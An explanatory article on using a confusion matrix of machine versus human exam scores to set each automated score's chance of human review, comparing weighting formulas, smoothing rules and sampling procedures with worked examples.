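# Choosing which machine-scored records human raters should check: sampling weights from a confusion matrix

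## Machine scoring and the limited budget for human review

Automated scoring uses software to grade work that has no answer key, mostly essays and recorded speech. The software makes mistakes, and human raters can re-score only as many answers as the exam provider will pay for, so the provider has to choose which ones to send them. One method bases this choice on the machine's past errors. The provider takes old answers that have both a machine score and a human score and works out how often each machine score was wrong. Each new answer then gets a chance of human review that rises with the error rate of its score. If the machine has usually been wrong when it gave a 2 and usually right when it gave a 4, a new answer scored 2 is more likely to go to a person than one scored 4. The same arithmetic works for any large set of items that a machine has sorted into classes, and the general term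 for such an item is a record.

The idea of grading essays by computer goes back to Ellis Page, who argued for it in 1967. Modern scoring engines learn from answers that people have already graded. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for speech: the engine measures features such as speaking rate, pauses and pronunciation, and a model trained on human scores turns those measurements into a score. Many language exams report results on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which has six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient.

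Because the engine was trained to imitate human raters, its score counts as an error when a human rater gives the same answer a different score. This convention is imperfect because human raters also disagree with each other. When two people scored a random sample of TOEFL writing answers, their ratings had a correlation of 0.85, while the machine's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of the two. For speaking, the figures were 0.96 and 0.89. So at least in writing, some of the differences counted as machine errors are probably disagreements that a second human rater would have produced too.

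### Between two ways of running an exam

Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, divided the language exams of the time into two groups. In the first, a human and a machine both scored every answer, and a second human settled any disagreement. Their example was TOEFL, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) English test, which cost about $230. Davis and Papageorgiou (2021), in *Complementary Strengths*, evaluated this kind of combined scoring for academic speaking. In the second group, the machine scored alone, as in the Duolingo English Test, which cost $49. Singla and colleagues said the lack of human raters was one of the main reasons for the lower price, though two prices are not enough to determine how much it contributed.

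In November 2021, Yaman Kumar Singla, Sriram Krishna, Rajiv Ratn Shah and Changyou Chen released a proposal for scoring exams more reliably than a machine alone and more cheaply than scoring everything twice. They published it in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in June 2022. They developed the method on a spoken-English exam run by the company Second Language Testing Inc. They favoured reward sampling, which draws records by how much a human correction is expected to change the test-taker's overall score, and used the matrix method, which they called uncertainty sampling, as a strong baseline.

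At least one existing system already worked in this middle ground, although they wrote that they knew of none. Xu, Brenchley and colleagues (2020), in *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test*, had already described it in Linguaskill, a Cambridge English exam. The Linguaskill engine attached measures of its own reliability to each response, and responses that fell below set thresholds went to human examiners. So did responses with very low or very high machine scores, because Cambridge's evaluation had found the machine less reliable at both ends of the scale. That last rule is similar to the matrix method but cruder, since it selects responses for review only by their machine scores.

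*Enhancing Marker Scoring Accuracy through Ordinal Confidence Modelling in Educational Assessments* (Chakravarty, Brenchley and colleagues, 2025) reports that many essay-scoring systems now release a machine score only if the estimated chance that it is correct for that record exceeds a threshold. ETS has moved in the same direction. In the version of TOEFL used since January 2026, human raters step in when the engine's confidence is low or it has difficulty scoring a response. Duolingo has stayed closer to its earlier practice. Its automated systems still score speaking and writing, and it used human ratings from a few thousand test sessions to evaluate them (Duolingo, 2025). Duolingo says its proctors review answers that software flags as off-topic or gibberish to check whether the test taker responded in good faith, not to score the answers again.

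### The problem

Suppose a machine has scored $N$ records. Record $i$ has the machine score $m_i$, and a human rater would give it the score $h_i$, which is unknown until a rater re-scores the record. The human budget $n$ is the number of records that raters can re-score, and it is often much smaller than $N$. The provider picks $n$ records, replaces their machine scores with human ones, and keeps the machine scores for the rest.

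If the machine made $E$ errors and the picked records contain $k$ of them, then $E-k$ errors remain after the review, and the share of correct scores rises from $1-E/N$ to $1-(E-k)/N$. The number $k$ is the yield of the review. Since $E$ and $N$ are fixed before the review begins, a good choice of records for this purpose is one that makes $k$ large. Confirming a machine score uses about as much of the review budget as overturning one, but adds nothing to $k$.

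The provider has a machine score for each new record but doesn't know which scores are wrong. It also has a table, built from old data, of how human scores were distributed for each machine score (the agreement matrix). The matrix method uses only the machine scores and this table, so two records with the same machine score always have the same chance of review, however different their answers are.

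### Three reasons to ask a human

A provider may pay people to rescore machine-scored records to correct errors, to measure the machine's accuracy, or to collect new human scores for training its next version. A sample that suits one of these purposes can be a poor fit for another.

Suppose a machine scores 1,000 records. It gives 800 of them scores that are right 85% of the time and the other 200 a score that is right only 35% of the time, so 750 records, or 75%, are scored correctly. Human raters can review 100 records. If the aim is to correct errors, all 100 should come from the group of 200, where raters would find about 65 errors. But the machine's overall accuracy, if estimated from that sample, would appear to be about 35%. A sample of 100 drawn evenly from the whole set would give an estimate near the true 75%, but raters would correct only about 25 errors.

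Singla and colleagues judged the records drawn for correction poorly suited to estimating accuracy, so they drew a second, smaller sample for that purpose. TOEFL currently keeps two streams separate as well. Certified raters review the answers on which the engine lacks confidence, and they also regularly review a random sample. Manna and colleagues say the random sample is used both to check quality and to inform updates to the engine. Corrections can sometimes be reused, however. Linguaskill's examiners corrected doubtful scores, and Cambridge then used their marks to train the machine further.

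When human scores are used as training data, their value depends on how much they would improve the next model, which is different from the chance that the current score is wrong. A human score that agrees with a low-confidence machine score can still improve the model, even though it does nothing for the test-taker, whose score was already right.

### Where the name comes from

The name "uncertainty sampling" comes from this third use of human labels, now called active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people will label for it to learn from. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) wanted to train software to recognise news stories on a given subject. Most subjects appear in few stories. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the category and people can label 500, a random sample will usually contain no examples of the category for the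 software to learn from.

Lewis and Gale started with a classifier trained on a handful of examples, which estimated the probability that each unlabelled text belonged to the category. A person labelled the few texts with estimates closest to 0.5, a new classifier learned from everything labelled so far, and the cycle repeated. They tested this on 319,463 news headlines and ten categories, with three starting examples and 249 rounds of four headlines each. In some cases, random selection needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same quality. In six of the ten categories, the 999 chosen headlines produced a better classifier than the full set did. Lewis and Gale took this as a sign that their training procedure made poor use of large samples, so the most extreme comparisons call for some caution.

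Lewis and Catlett explained the term in the same year in *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning*, describing the approach as a combination of stratified and sequential sampling. Stratified sampling divides a population into groups and draws from each at its own rate, while sequential sampling uses earlier results to guide later choices. Lewis and Catlett used a classifier that needed little computation to choose training examples for one that needed more, and these samples gave lower error rates than random samples ten times larger. They also warned that the class frequencies in such a sample are "severely distorted", and had to adjust the second classifier's training to compensate.

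The matrix method is stratified but not sequential. It groups records by machine score and reviews each group at its own rate, and the raters' findings don't change the machine or the rates along the way. It also draws records at random, with probabilities proportional to a weight for each score, whereas Lewis and Gale always took the most uncertain examples. The purpose differs too, because in exam scoring the human label goes to the test-taker as a corrected score. Evidence that uncertainty sampling reduces the labels needed for training therefore doesn't show that it finds many errors in a finished set of scores.

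### Uniform random auditing

The natural baseline is uniform random auditing, in which every record has the same chance, $n/N$, of going to a human rater. Each of the $E$ errors then has that chance of coming to light, so the expected yield is

$$E \times \frac{n}{N} = n \times (\text{the machine's error rate}).$$

With the 1,000 records above, 100 reviews find 25 errors on average. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about four, so finding 20 or 30 would not be unusual. The other 75 or so reviews confirm scores that were already right. Singla and colleagues motivate their work with the same figure, noting that only about one random review in four is useful when a machine is 75% accurate. More reviews are wasted as accuracy rises, and at 95% accuracy, 95 in 100 correct nothing.

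Auditing a uniform random tenth of the records removes, on average, a tenth of the errors. In the example, that raises the share of correct scores from 75% to 77.5%, a small gain for 100 human ratings. But uniform auditing requires no knowledge of where the machine goes wrong, so outdated knowledge cannot skew the selection. The share of errors among the reviewed records is also an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole set. The 75 ratings that confirm the machine's scores correct nothing, but they contribute to that estimate.

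### Accuracy and quadratic weighted kappa

Accuracy is the share of records on which the machine score equals the human score. It is easy to understand, but it treats small and large errors the same. The machine on its own gave the same CEFR grade as the examiners on 56.8% of 9,286 Linguaskill tests, and came within one grade on 96.6%.

Accuracy can also make a useless machine look better than it is. Examiners placed about 36% of those Linguaskill tests at B1, so a program that ignored the speech and awarded B1 to everyone would be about 36% accurate.

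Researchers in automated scoring therefore often report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) as well. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale and compares the total with what chance would produce:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (m_i-h_i)^2 \text{ over all records}}{\text{average of } (m_i-h_j)^2 \text{ over all pairs } i, j}$$

The denominator is the disagreement we would expect if the machine had assigned the same scores in random order. It is calculated by pairing every machine score with every human score, including those of other records. Perfect agreement gives a QWK of 1, while the program that awards B1 to everyone gets 0.

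Here are two machines that score the same five records on a scale from 1 to 5, each with one mistake:

| Record | Human score | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **QWK** | | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Machine A is off by one point on the last record, so its average squared error is 1/5, or 0.2. The chance level, which is the average squared error over all 25 pairs, is 3.4, so its QWK is 1 − 0.2/3.4, or 0.94. Machine B is off by four points, so its average squared error is 16/5, or 3.2. Its chance level is 4.0, which gives a QWK of 0.20.

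Having a human review record 5 would correct each machine's only error. Accuracy would rise by 0.20 for both machines, but QWK would rise by 0.06 for machine A and 0.80 for machine B. Yield, like accuracy, gives every error the same weight, so a method that maximises yield can use the available reviews on many small errors and leave a few large ones uncorrected.

Which measure matters more depends on what people do with the scores. Chakravarty and colleagues preferred plain agreement on the CEFR grade, arguing that exam staff can interpret it more easily. Singla and colleagues reported both accuracy and QWK on test-takers' overall scores instead of on single answers, because admissions and job interviews depend on the overall score.

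## The matrix of machine scores against human scores

The agreement matrix starts as a table of counts, with a row for each machine score and a column for each human score. Each cell shows how many of the old records had that pair of scores. Here are the counts for 200 invented answers on a scale with only three scores:

| | Human 2 | Human 3 | Human 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine 2** | 18 | 18 | 4 | 40 |
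| **Machine 3** | 2 | 72 | 16 | 90 |
| **Machine 4** | 0 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 20 | 100 | 80 | 200 |

The cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right give the number of answers on which the machine and human agreed. They add up to 150, so the machine's accuracy is 75%. Each of the other cells gives the number of errors of one kind. For example, 16 answers have a machine score of 3 and a human score of 4.

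### Dividing by rows or by columns

To turn the counts into probabilities, the provider has to divide them by a total. Dividing each count by its row total gives the agreement matrix:

| | Human 2 | Human 3 | Human 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine 2** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| **Machine 3** | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| **Machine 4** | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Each row shows how humans scored the answers that the machine gave a particular score, as proportions that add up to 1. The diagonal cell is the class precision, $p$, and the error rate for that score is $e = 1 - p$. The machine was wrong on 55% of the answers it scored 2, 20% of those it scored 3 and 14% of those it scored 4.

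Dividing by the column totals gives a different table:

| | Human 2 | Human 3 | Human 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine 2** | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| **Machine 3** | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| **Machine 4** | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Now each column adds up to 1, and its diagonal cell is the share of answers with that human score to which the machine gave the same score. Machine-learning researchers call this share recall.

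For score 2 the two figures are far apart. The machine recognised 18 of the 20 answers that humans scored 2, so its recall is 0.90. But it also gave a 2 to 22 better answers, so only 18 of its 40 twos were right. Answers worth a 3 are five times as common as answers worth a 2, and when the machine marks down 18% of them, they match the correct twos in number. Bayes' rule connects the two figures:

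$$P(h=2 \mid m=2) = \frac{P(m=2 \mid h=2)\,P(h=2)}{P(m=2)} = \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{0.20} = 0.45$$

A new record has no human score yet, so the provider can look up only the row figure. The column figure requires the human score, and a provider that had it would have no reason to ask for a review. Using the column figures by mistake would make 2 look like the machine's most reliable score when it is the least reliable. The formula also contains $P(h=2)$, the share of answers that deserve a 2, so class precision can change with the mix of test-takers even if the machine scores each kind of answer as before.

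### Maps and medical records

Map-makers use the same two figures. A land-cover map assigns each patch of ground to a class such as forest or cropland, and people check a sample of places on the map against better information. Map-makers call class precision "user's accuracy". For forest, it is the probability that a spot marked as forest really is forest, which is what someone using the map wants to know. They call recall "producer's accuracy", which here is the share of real forest that the map shows as forest. *Accuracy Assessment: A User's Perspective* (Story and Congalton, 1986) discusses the map user's side of the question.

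*Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both figures, because different uses of a map depend on different ones. A government that sends officers to stop illegal deforestation wants high user's accuracy, since every false alarm wastes a trip. An exam provider looking for mistakes instead favours checking scores with low user's accuracy.

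Dividing by the true class also helps to judge raters when nobody knows the truth. For example, several doctors may record the same fact about a patient and disagree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in such cases. Each doctor has a matrix with the probability of each possible answer for each true state of the patient. The method uses the current matrices to estimate how likely each true state is for each patient, uses those probabilities as fractional counts to recalculate the matrices, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

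Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the guide to a statistical programming language, sets out the model behind the first step. In that model, the probability that patient $i$ has true state $k$ is proportional to

$$\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k}(y_{ij}),$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common state $k$ is and $\theta_{j,k}(y_{ij})$ is the probability that doctor $j$ gives the answer $y_{ij}$ when the true state is $k$. With one rater and a known matrix, this becomes the Bayes calculation above. A provider that treats the human score as correct can skip all this and count agreements directly, though the model becomes relevant once human raters disagree among themselves.

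### Which axis holds the machine

Papers differ on whether machine scores go in the rows or the columns, so a reader has to check the axis labels before using a published matrix. Singla and colleagues put machine scores in the rows, while Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) put human labels there in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*. They wanted a language model to label each sentence of a worked maths solution by the kind of step it represents, and they compared GPT-5's labels with human ones.

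Human annotators labelled 1,407 sentences "Analyze" and GPT-5 labelled 1,115, and they agreed on 1,031. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on 84 of the sentences it labelled "Analyze", or about 8%. A reader who mistook the rows, which are human labels, for machine labels would calculate 376 errors out of 1,407, or 27%.

The mistake would also change which label looks worse. GPT-5 used "Implement" 2,976 times and was right 2,542 times, an error rate of 15%, but the same misreading gives 5%. The reader would send "Analyze" sentences for review first, although "Implement" was about twice as likely to be wrong. (The cells add up to 7,799 sentences, while the paper gives the total as 7,067, so these rates may not be exact.)

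Rows that add up to 1 can hold either machine scores or human scores, so checking the sums doesn't show which. If the rows hold human scores and the paper prints only probabilities, the reader also needs the number of records with each human score. Multiplying each row by its number restores the counts, and dividing those counts by the total for each machine score gives class precision.

### The row for Low B1

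Singla and colleagues printed a sample matrix on a scale based on the CEFR, with B1 and B2 each split into a low and a high half. When the machine gave Low B1, the human scores had these probabilities:

| A2 | Low B1 | High B1 | Low B2 | High B2 | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0057 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.0029 | 0 |

The diagonal cell for Low B1 is 0.61, so the class precision is 61% and the error rate is 39%. If the machine gives Low B1 to 100 new answers and its error pattern has not changed, we would expect human raters to change about 39 of them.

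The other cells show which scores those answers would get from human raters. The human score was higher in about 38% of cases and lower in about 0.6%. On average, humans scored these answers about half a step higher than the machine did. A test-taker with a Low B1 from this machine therefore has much more to gain than to lose from a review. The error rate alone doesn't show this, because it would be the same if the machine's scores had been too high.

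The cells also separate near errors, which are one step from the human score on the scale, from distant errors, which are two or more steps away. Near errors make up about 28% of the Low B1 answers and distant errors about 11%. Distant errors are less than a third of the mistakes in this row, but they account for about 63% of the squared distance that QWK penalises.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, attribute one-step errors to "boundary ambiguity", meaning small differences of interpretation between neighbouring levels, and larger errors to "conceptual misidentification", meaning a deeper misunderstanding of what the scale measures. They asked two annotators to label samples from four educational tasks and then rank the tasks by how clear the boundaries between levels were. The tasks the annotators ranked least clear also had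 the most one-step errors. This supports the distinction, but the test was small.

The distance between two scores also depends on how finely the exam divides its scale. Low B1 and Low B2 are two steps apart here but one CEFR grade apart. If the exam reported whole grades, the 27% of answers that humans placed at High B1 would count as correct, and the machine would be right on 88% of the answers in this row.

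### Errors in the scoring rules

A large number off the diagonal means that machine and human often disagree in a particular way, but the reason isn't visible in the matrix. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) use the matrix to look for one possible cause, faults in the written rules annotators use to choose labels.

In one of Tai and Li's two applications, a language model sorted news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. Of the reports that humans had labelled "Other", the model gave only 42% the same label and put 30% under "Assassination". Tai and Li compared a handful of the affected reports with the labelling rules. The guidance on assassination covered bodies found with bullet wounds and did not explicitly require that the victim had been singled out. The definition of "Other" was little more than an instruction to use it when nothing else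 fitted.

Tai and Li rewrote both entries and tested the new versions on reports they had not used for the diagnosis. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They did not change the rule for another weak class, government attacks on civilians, because humans had given nearly identical reports different labels.

An exam provider could examine its matrix in the same way. If humans give High B1 to many answers that the machine scored Low B1, the scoring guide may not separate the two levels clearly. Rewriting the guide might prevent errors that reviewers would have to correct one at a time. Rewriting wouldn't help if the guide were already clear and the machine were failing to apply it.

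### Choosing the old records

Singla and colleagues say the matrix can come from validation data or past tests. Validation data are human-scored records that the developers kept out of the machine's training.

The matrix must come from records the machine was not trained on. Training fits the machine to the human scores in its training records, so it usually agrees with those scores more often than with human scores on new answers. If the machine had memorised all its training records, a matrix built from them would have 1 in every diagonal cell, and the provider would learn nothing about the machine's errors on new answers. Partial memorising can also mislead, especially if it affects some scores more than others. For example, a rare score with only a few training examples might look safe because the machine had memorised them.

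Singla and colleagues had no ready-made matrix for their experiment, so they calculated one from the training set and tested the method on the rest of the data. If the scoring models were trained on the same set, the class precisions in that matrix were probably too high. The researchers sensibly kept all of a candidate's answers on the same side of the split. Otherwise the same voice could appear in both training and testing, which would make the test easier than a real exam with new candidates.

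Held-back training data may not be enough to measure a model's accuracy. Tyukavina and colleagues advise against using it to assess a map, because its labels can share errors with the labels used to train the model. In an exam, if the raters who produced the training scores were too generous to fluent speakers, the machine would learn to score those speakers too high. Its inflated scores would then match the held-back scores from the same raters and be counted as correct.

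The old records also need to contain each score in roughly the proportion that the provider expects in the new records. Researchers often draw similar numbers from each class so that rare classes are well represented, but this changes class precision. In their second application, Tai and Li had a model classify statements about European Council summits. Humans had labelled 50 of the 172 statements in the sample "Descriptive". The model gave 41 of those 50 the same label but used it 70 times in total, so its precision for that label was 0.59.

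In the full collection, 60.5% of the statements are "Descriptive", compared with 29% of the sample. If the model correctly labelled the same share of "Descriptive" statements there and mislabelled the same share of other statements as "Descriptive", its precision for that label would be about 0.84, so 16% of its "Descriptive" labels would be wrong instead of 41%. The sample is still usable if each record is weighted by the number of records it represents.

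### Rows with few records

Every probability in the matrix is an estimate from a limited number of old records. If a row contains $r$ independent records, the standard error of its class precision is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}.$$

With 20 records and $p = 0.7$, the standard error is about 0.10, so the true value could easily be 0.6 or 0.8. Halving the standard error takes four times as many records.

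In the 200-answer example, the machine's twos have a class precision of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.08, and its threes have 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the threes at 0.80 and the fours at 0.86 is about the size of its own standard error, so it is too small to show which score is more reliable.

The Low B1 row seems to rest on more data. Its smallest non-zero probabilities, 0.0029 and 0.0057, fit one and two records out of about 350. If the row is that size, the 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.026, and the zero at the end is still compatible with a true error rate of almost 1%, since a sample of 350 can miss an error that rare.

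Very small rows can produce a class precision of exactly 1 by chance. Suppose the machine gave a particular score to only ten old records and was right every time. If the true class precision were 0.8, this would happen about one time in nine. The original weight formula turns $p = 1$ into a weight of zero, so no new record with that score would ever go to a rater, and the provider would never discover the mistake.

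A common remedy is to add one imaginary correct record and one imaginary error to the row. This is add-one smoothing, and with $k$ correct records out of $r$ it gives

$$p = \frac{k+1}{r+2}.$$

A row with ten correct scores out of ten gets an adjusted accuracy of 11/12, or about 0.92, which leaves an error rate of about 8%. The same adjustment changes almost nothing in a row of 350 records.

Adding one to every cell of the row is a much stronger correction. On a six-score scale, it adds one correct record and five errors, so ten correct out of ten becomes 11/16, or 0.69. Stan's documentation suggests starting values for Dawid and Skene's matrices based on raters usually being right. For a row with six possible scores, using these values is equivalent to adding 20 imaginary records, 15 of them correct, so ten out of ten would become 25/30, or 0.83.

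The same ten records therefore give an error rate of 0%, 8%, 17% or 31%, depending on the rule. More human scores for that row would bring these rates closer together, and a provider that knows which rows have few human scores can ask for more before using the matrix.

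## From a matrix row to a chance of review

Singla and colleagues turn the agreement matrix into chances of review in four steps:

1. For each new record, look up the matrix row for its machine score.
2. Take the cross-entropy between that row and an ideal row, in which the machine is always right. The result is the record's uncertainty weight, $w$.
3. Add up the weights of all the records and divide each weight by the total, so that the results sum to 1.
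4. Draw $n$ records at random without replacement, using these results as the probabilities.

### The cross-entropy of a row

Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. If the outcomes occur with probabilities $q_k$ and a forecast gave them probabilities $r_k$, the cross-entropy is

$$H(q, r) = -\sum_k q_k \log r_k.$$

The term $-\log r_k$ is zero when the forecast gives outcome $k$ a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Developers often train classifiers by minimising this quantity. In the usual training formula, which appears in Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, $q$ puts all its probability on the true class and $r$ is the model's forecast for one record. The matrix method instead puts all of $q$'s probability on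 the machine's score and uses the matrix row as $r$.

For Low B1, the ideal distribution is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the row is (0.0057, 0.61, 0.27, 0.11, 0.0029, 0). The zeros in the ideal distribution remove every term but one, which leaves

$$w = -\log 0.61 = 0.494.$$

In general, the weight is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the class precision. The value 0.494 uses the natural logarithm. Base 2 would give 0.713, but changing the base multiplies every weight by the same factor, and that factor cancels in step 3.

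The order of the two distributions matters, and the wording in Singla and colleagues' paper leaves it unclear. If the row supplied the $q_k$ and the ideal distribution supplied the $r_k$, the 0.27 for High B1 would multiply $-\log 0$, and the result would be infinite. The same would happen for any row with at least one error, however rare, so nearly every score would have the same infinite weight. The method is therefore usable only if the ideal distribution supplies the $q_k$ and the row supplies the $r_k$.

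$-\log p$ depends only on the diagonal cell, so the weight for Low B1 would still be 0.494 if all the errors in that row were four steps off instead of mostly one. For the same reason, the provider needs only one number for each possible score, however many records there are.

### An example with three scores

Suppose a machine has given 1,000 records one of three scores, A, B or C, and raters can review 200 of them:

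| Machine score | Records | Class precision $p$ | Weight $-\log p$ | Records × weight | Expected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 52.7 | 35 |
| B | 300 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 107.0 | 72 |
| C | 200 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 138.6 | 93 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | | | 298.3 | 200 |

The last column shows the 200 reviews divided in proportion to the column before it. For C, that is 200 × 138.6/298.3, or about 93. A record scored C therefore has a 46% chance of review, compared with 24% for B and 7% for A. Under uniform random auditing, every record would have a 20% chance, and raters would check, on average, 100 records scored A, 60 scored B and 40 scored C.

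If the matrix still describes the machine correctly, we expect 760 of the 1,000 scores to be right. Of the 240 errors, 50 would be among the As, 90 among the Bs and 100 among the Cs.

### Other weights

Singla and colleagues do not argue that $-\log p$ is the best weight for finding errors, and a provider could use a different formula in step 2. The table compares five candidates. The entropy and distance figures for the first three columns assume that all the errors fall on one neighbouring score.

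| Weight | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ | Low B1 row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log p$ | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.494 |
| Error rate, $1-p$ | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.390 |
| $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.488 |
| Entropy of the row | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.944 |
| Expected distance in steps | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.504 |

Only the ratios within a line matter, since step 3 rescales the weights.

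**The error rate** is the easiest weight to explain to exam staff, because a record that is twice as likely to be wrong is twice as likely to go to a rater. It is almost the same as $-\log p$ for accurate scores, but $-\log p$ rises faster as precision falls. In the example, error-rate weights would send raters about 42 As, 75 Bs and 83 Cs. Using $-\log p$ instead moves roughly ten reviews to C, where each review is most likely to find an error.

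The logarithm exaggerates small differences among very inaccurate scores. A score with a class precision of 0.01 has twice the weight of one with 0.1, although 100 reviews would find about 99 errors for the first and 90 for the second. The logarithm also magnifies mistakes in the matrix. If an estimate of $p$ falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the estimated error rate rises by about 6%, but $-\log p$ rises by 30%.

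Making the chance of review proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ suits a provider that wants to measure accuracy. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives the general rule that, for estimating an average, the best chance of review is proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error. Here the prediction for each record is $p$, the expected share of records with the same score that are right. The outcome is 1 if the record is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$.

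This weight is the same at $p = 0.1$ as at $p = 0.9$. If a score is wrong nine times out of ten, raters can correct many errors by reviewing it, but it adds little uncertainty about the overall accuracy because the provider can already predict most of the outcomes. In the example, raters would get about 77 As, 71 Bs and 52 Cs using the square root. The As get the most reviews because there are so many of them.

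When the records differ in importance, the provider can multiply each record's sampling weight by its size. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, estimated how much of $126.4 billion in grants to US colleges and universities had a stated research purpose. Software had labelled donors' short descriptions of their grants, and people could read only some of them. Koomullil made each description's chance of being read by a person proportional to the money it represented times $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, where $f$ was the predicted probability that a human reader would call it research.

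**The entropy of the row**, $-\sum_k r_k \log r_k$, measures how hard the human score is to predict. For Low B1 it is 0.944, almost twice $-\log p$, because High B1 and Low B2 are also plausible. Entropy depends on both the number of errors and how they are spread. With a class precision of 0.1, entropy is 0.325 if all the errors fall on one other score and 1.774 if they are spread evenly over five.

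Entropy is closer to the original meaning of uncertainty sampling than $-\log p$ is, because Lewis and Gale chose texts with a probability near 0.5. With two classes and a classifier that always picks the likelier one, $p$ never falls below 0.5, so both weights rank records in the same order. The rankings can differ greatly when a machine is consistently wrong. Suppose humans agree with a certain machine score 5% of the time and give the next score up 95% of the time. The entropy is 0.199, lower than for a score that is right 90% of the time, while $-\log p$ is 3.0. The provider would do better to raise all those scores by one step, which would make 95% of them right without human review.

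**The expected distance of the error**, $\sum_k r_k |k-m|$, suits exams in which large mistakes do more harm than small ones. Haas and Hüllermeier object to entropy on ordered scales because it stays the same when probabilities are swapped between levels. For example, swapping the Low B1 row's probabilities for High B1 and High B2 changes neither its entropy nor its $-\log p$, but it raises the expected distance from 0.50 to 1.04 steps because the common error is now three steps instead of one. A provider that cares about QWK could use the squared distance, which would rise from 0.74 to 2.88.

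Haas and Hüllermeier also consider the variance of the distribution, which does take distance into account, but from the row's own average rather than from the machine's score. For Low B1, the variance is about 0.50, while the average squared distance from the machine's score is 0.74, because human scores in that row average about half a step above Low B1. Both measures also treat every step on the scale as equally large, which Haas and Hüllermeier call disputable. Reward sampling goes further by using the expected change in the candidate score.

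### Scores with no errors or no correct records

If $p = 1$, the weight is zero and raters never check records with that score, unless the provider applies the add-one rule from the previous section. With that rule, ten correct records out of ten give a weight of 0.087, a little below the weight of A in the example.

If $p = 0$, the weight is infinite, and step 3 would divide infinity by infinity. Some software, including the Python data library pandas, rejects infinite weights. A precision of zero often comes from a very small row. If the machine gave a particular score to only one old record and got it wrong, the add-one rule gives a precision of 1/3 and a weight of 1.10. If a score never occurred in the old data, the matrix has no row for it, and the same rule gives a precision of 1/2, the same as C. If a large row contains no correct records, the provider can review every record with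 that score or replace the score with the one humans usually gave.

Another remedy is to add a small constant to every weight. Singla and colleagues add 0.001 in reward sampling so that every record has some chance of review, but they describe no such constant for uncertainty sampling. Adding 0.001 there would make little difference. If A had a precision of 1 in the example, the expected number of reviews across all 500 As would be only about 0.4.

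A provider can guarantee a more useful minimum by drawing part of the sample uniformly. If $W$ is the sum of all the weights and $\lambda$ is the share of the budget set aside for uniform draws, the target chance for record $i$ is

$$\pi_i = (1-\lambda)\frac{n w_i}{W} + \lambda\frac{n}{N}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a budget of 200, every record in the example has at least a 2% chance of review. Even if A had a weight of zero, raters would see about ten As.

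Koomullil tested an equal mixture of this kind by hiding existing human labels and revealing only those that each sampling rule selected. With 100 labels and well-calibrated predictions, the typical error in the estimated total was $0.16 billion for the uncertainty-based rule and $0.20 billion for the mixture. In a separate test on a larger pool, with overconfident predictions, the error was $2.39 billion for the uncertainty-based rule and $1.16 billion for the mixture. The uncertainty-based rule had almost never selected texts on which the predictions were confident but wrong.

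In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), uncertainty sampling typically worked best when mixed with uniform draws that got three quarters of the weight. Both results concern estimation, so they don't show what share is best for a provider that wants to correct errors. But if the matrix wrongly implied that a score was almost certainly correct, raters would miss errors in the same way.

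### Drawing without replacement

Step 4 draws without replacement so that raters don't score the same record twice. The simplest procedure is to draw one record with the probabilities from step 3, set it aside, rescale the remaining probabilities and repeat until there are $n$ records.

On the first draw, a record scored C is 6.6 times as likely to be drawn as one scored A, which is the ratio of their weights. But the Cs leave the pool faster, so later draws fall increasingly on As and Bs. A record's inclusion probability, its chance of being anywhere in the sample, is therefore only roughly proportional to its weight. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) point out in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* that in the extreme case, where the sample is the whole population, every record has an inclusion probability of 1, whatever its weight.

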